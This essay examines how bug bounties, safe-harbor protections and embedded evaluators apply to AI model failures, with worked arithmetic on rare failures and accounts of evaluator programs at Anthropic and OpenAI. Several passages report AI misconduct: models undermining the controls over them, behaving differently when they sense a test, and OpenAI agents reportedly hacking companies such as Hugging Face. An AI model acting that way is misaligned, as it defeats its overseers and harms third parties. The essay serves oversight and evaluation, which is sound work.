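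## Which lessons carry over to AI models

Suppose the online shop with the invoice flaw sells cleaning products and adds an AI assistant to its website. In about one of every 1,000 conversations about stains, the assistant tells a customer to mix two products that give off a poisonous gas, even though nobody is attacking the shop. A hunter who reports this advice may never get the assistant to repeat it, whereas the invoice flaw appears every time someone changes the digit.

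| Feature | Typical software vulnerability | Typical model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same steps, same result | Appears in only some attempts |
| Location | Identifiable code | Tendencies spread through the trained model |
| Boundary | One repair, one flaw | No agreed line between one failure and the next |
| Repair | A patch | Retraining, a filter or new instructions |
| Later versions | Usually stays fixed | May return in another form after retraining |
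| Visibility | Often anyone with the product | Sometimes only people with internal records |

Some software flaws are intermittent too. In a race condition, a program fails only when two operations happen in a particular order, perhaps once in thousands of runs. A programmer who suspects a race condition can read the code and show that this order is possible, but nobody can yet read a trained model reliably enough to confirm a suspected failure this way. Some model failures, however, are easy to repeat, such as a jailbreak that works on nearly every attempt. Software bounties are a good guide to handling those failures up to the point of repair.

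Ordinary code can also limit the harm from some model failures. If the assistant revealed other customers' addresses, the shop could give it access only to the current customer's records. The advice to mix the two cleaning products is harder to stop. A filter could block any answer that mentions both products, but it would also block warnings against mixing them, and it might miss an answer that used a brand name.

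The product can also change while a hunter is testing it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers often need lasting access to an unchanging version of a model. They add that when a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model, a separate filter or the interface blocked it. A developer may therefore close a report because the failure has stopped, even though only the filter has changed and the model would still fail without it.

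### A failure that appears once in 1,000 attempts

If each attempt independently has a probability p of producing the failure, the chance that n attempts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For the cleaning advice, p is 0.001. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 37% chance of missing the failure, and one who makes 3,000 has about a 5% chance. Brady and colleagues' model of software testing uses nearly the same arithmetic. A tester who has found a software bug can usually repeat it at will, but anyone trying to confirm the AI model's failure faces the same low odds on each attempt.

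If a bug hunter's prompt triggers a flaw about once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer who repeats it ten times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may reject a true report. After 100 attempts, the chance is still about 90%. Getting a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once takes about 3,000 attempts, which would cost $30 for short answers at one cent each or $6,000 for agent tasks at $2 each.

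Checking the repair is just as hard. If the shop retrains the assistant and the retraining changes nothing, it still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts. A repair that only halved the failure rate would show no failures in 3,000 attempts 22% of the time.

A developer running a bounty program for rare failures could accept a conversation as proof if it matched the developer's logs, then make the repeat attempts itself. But this shifts the work of checking from the hunter to the developer, which encourages hunters to send weak reports, as Laszka and colleagues showed for software.

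Duplicates are also harder to recognise. Suppose a second hunter reports that the assistant recommended the same mixture in a conversation about drains. A software vendor could check the code to see whether one patch would fix both problems. The shop would have to fix the first failure and then measure whether the second had gone too, which would take thousands of attempts each time. Hunters will send hundreds of variations if the shop pays for every new wording, but if it pays only once for "dangerous advice", almost every later report will count as a duplicate.

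Rediscovery also becomes harder to interpret. If two hunters each try the right prompt 500 times, each has a 39% chance of seeing the failure, but the chance that both see it is only 15%. A low rate of duplicates could therefore come from luck, even if many people would think to try the same prompt.

A rare failure is more serious when someone can keep trying to trigger it. An attacker who needs only one success can easily make 3,000 attempts, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is almost as useful to them as a reliable method. When the failure happens by accident, the number of people exposed matters more. If 50,000 customers a day ask an assistant about stains and it gives dangerous advice at that rate, it does so about 50 times a day. At a shop that gets 50 such questions a day, it does so about once every three weeks.

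CVSS doesn't measure how often an unprovoked failure happens, and that rate is hard to estimate. Three failures in 3,000 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 4,800 and 1 in 340. OpenAI's 50% rule for prompt injections avoids much of this estimation problem but excludes rare failures.

### Which failures outsiders can reach

The calculation changes if the failure depends on who is asking. Suppose the assistant always gives the dangerous advice to one customer in 1,000, because of how that person writes, and never to anyone else. One hunter who makes 1,000 attempts in their usual style has a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, while there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 different people will see it if each makes a single attempt. This is a strong argument for inviting many outsiders to test a model, much like Brady and colleagues' argument for using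 different testers.

There is some evidence that outside searches also help find flaws in AI models. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outside researchers found in released models, including weaknesses in languages with little training text. They argue that a company's own safety team may be too small or too uniform to represent users around the world. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, three of the same researchers urged Congress to create bounties for flaws in algorithms, arguing that AI companies' small teams couldn't cover the full range of risks.

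However varied they are, customers can find only failures that appear in the product. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, is now looking inside OpenAI for what it calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine:

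- whether training encourages subversion
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally
- whether the model's reasoning would reveal it

A bug hunter with an ordinary account could work on the second. The first needs training records, and the third needs internal logs. The fourth is hard to study through a product that shows only a summary of the model's reasoning.

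Hunters also can't easily recreate several months of an agent's work, or test a version the developer hasn't released. Even when they can create the right situation, the model may behave differently because the situation looks like a test. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do.

Cost is another obstacle. Suppose a hunter suspects ten rare behaviours in an agent, only one of which is real, and each attempt costs $2. Testing each of the nine false leads 3,000 times costs $54,000, and finding the real failure adds about $2,000 on average. OpenAI's top reward for this kind of report, $7,500, would cover less than a seventh of the total. The company could search its existing records for the same behaviour, and it wouldn't need every search to pay for itself.

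A bounty can still help catch a rare failure that a customer happens to see. The customer didn't have to search for it, so even a small reward may be enough to get a report. The program would work more like an accident-reporting system than a contest, and it would need to accept reports of failures that the customer can't reproduce.

### Protecting people who test models

Outsiders who try to break a model's safeguards often violate its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's system. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

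The researchers proposed two promises. The legal one would extend software safe harbor protections to research on a model's behaviour. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep details confidential for up to 90 days.

The second promise, called a technical safe harbor, concerns accounts. The developer would try not to penalise good-faith researchers. It would also give them a way to appeal, restore any accounts it had closed by mistake, and offer a research program with independent review of applications. Losing an account can do more damage to someone researching AI models than to someone testing a public website, because the AI researcher may need the same account for all their other work.

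The evidence of harm to research came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that these discussions left out people whom the risks had deterred from safety research altogether. They are good evidence of what kinds of obstacles exist, but not of how common those obstacles are.

One objection is that someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on a person's conduct, which the developer or a court would judge afterwards, so malicious users would remain liable. That is a good answer for the legal promise but a weaker one for accounts, because closing an account can prevent further dangerous answers, which a later judgement can't undo.

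Another proposal is to let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. This would reduce the risk of misuse without leaving the choice to the developer, but it would also exclude some independent hunters, who may be the most likely to try something unusual. Excluding them seems reasonable when the tests involve dangerous biology, but there seems to be little reason to require approval to test for ordinary mistakes, such as bad cleaning advice.

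Appeals would also cost money. If a developer closes 10,000 accounts a month, 2,000 of the owners say they were doing research, and each appeal takes half an hour to review, the developer would need about six full-time reviewers. Longpre and colleagues report that some companies already had backlogs of applications to their research programs.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a hunter may have to report it to several developers, each with its own forms and rules. To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report, disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

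Sharing a report widely also makes a leak more likely. If ten companies receive a working jailbreak and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it before the others are ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The system could reduce this risk by testing each model itself and sending the full prompt only to developers whose models fail. Someone would have to pay for those tests and for sorting the reports, which could become expensive given the flood of AI-written reports of software flaws.

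Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes several ways for outsiders to report security flaws and other safety problems.

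In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the AI terms build on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and HackerOne's safe harbor for software. Each developer still has to adopt the terms, and a legal promise alone doesn't stop an automated system from closing a researcher's account.

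### Bringing outsiders inside

Outsiders need an agreement with the developer to examine training records or unreleased models, because legal protection doesn't give them access. The table compares two kinds of agreement with the two kinds of bounty.

| | Open bounty | Invited bounty | Contracted evaluator | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public product | Product, sometimes before release | Models and documents named in an agreement | Internal tools, records and staff, with exceptions |
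| Independence | Hunters choose targets within the scope; company judges reports | Company chooses hunters and judges reports | Company chooses evaluator; both agree on questions | Company chooses evaluator, who may set priorities |
| Secrecy | Depends on the program | Usually a broad confidentiality agreement | Company may have to approve publication | Company may redact some information |
| Who pays | Company, for accepted reports | Company, for accepted reports | Company or donors | Company or donors |

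In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly committed to embedded evaluation. That summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked several companies, most seriously Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside his company. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

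Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who can watch models during training, follow release decisions, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, almost 12 times what Google paid all its bounty hunters in 2025.

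On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

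Other evaluators have less freedom. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. In the table's terms, SecureBio is closer to a contracted evaluator.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review published in November, shows both the value and the limits of internal access. METR studied Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks, interviewed employees and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

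No bounty hunter could have reached that conclusion, because the evidence included results from unreleased models. Readers can't fully check it either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own work. By contrast, when a hunter publishes a software flaw, anyone with the old version can usually repeat the steps.

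OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

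These terms fall short of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

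The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the assessments but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Still, METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and Apollo can say publicly what it was unable to examine. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

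Contact with staff is important because employees may know which records are missing or which tests failed, but it also causes conflict. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, while OpenAI said they had violated its rules on sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious about talking to an evaluator.

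Evaluators also need enough time. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses this as evidence against the new program. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The four-month assessment should help, although its scope is narrower than everything that might have gone wrong.

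Payment also raises a question about independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). An evaluator that charges no fee still depends on the company for future access. Pooled funding wouldn't remove that dependence unless someone other than the developer also chose the evaluators.

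Even a well-funded evaluator with full access has no agreed test for some of the most serious risks, such as whether a model might try to escape human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature for this reason. A bounty avoids part of this problem when a hunter can demonstrate a specific failure. An evaluator who concludes that such a failure is unlikely must rely much more on judgement, so readers need to see as much of the evidence as possible.

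OpenAI hopes its assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To test this, OpenAI could ask its staff to list the failures they know about before each assessment. The assessors could then publish how many of their findings were not on that list, even if they had to keep the details secret.
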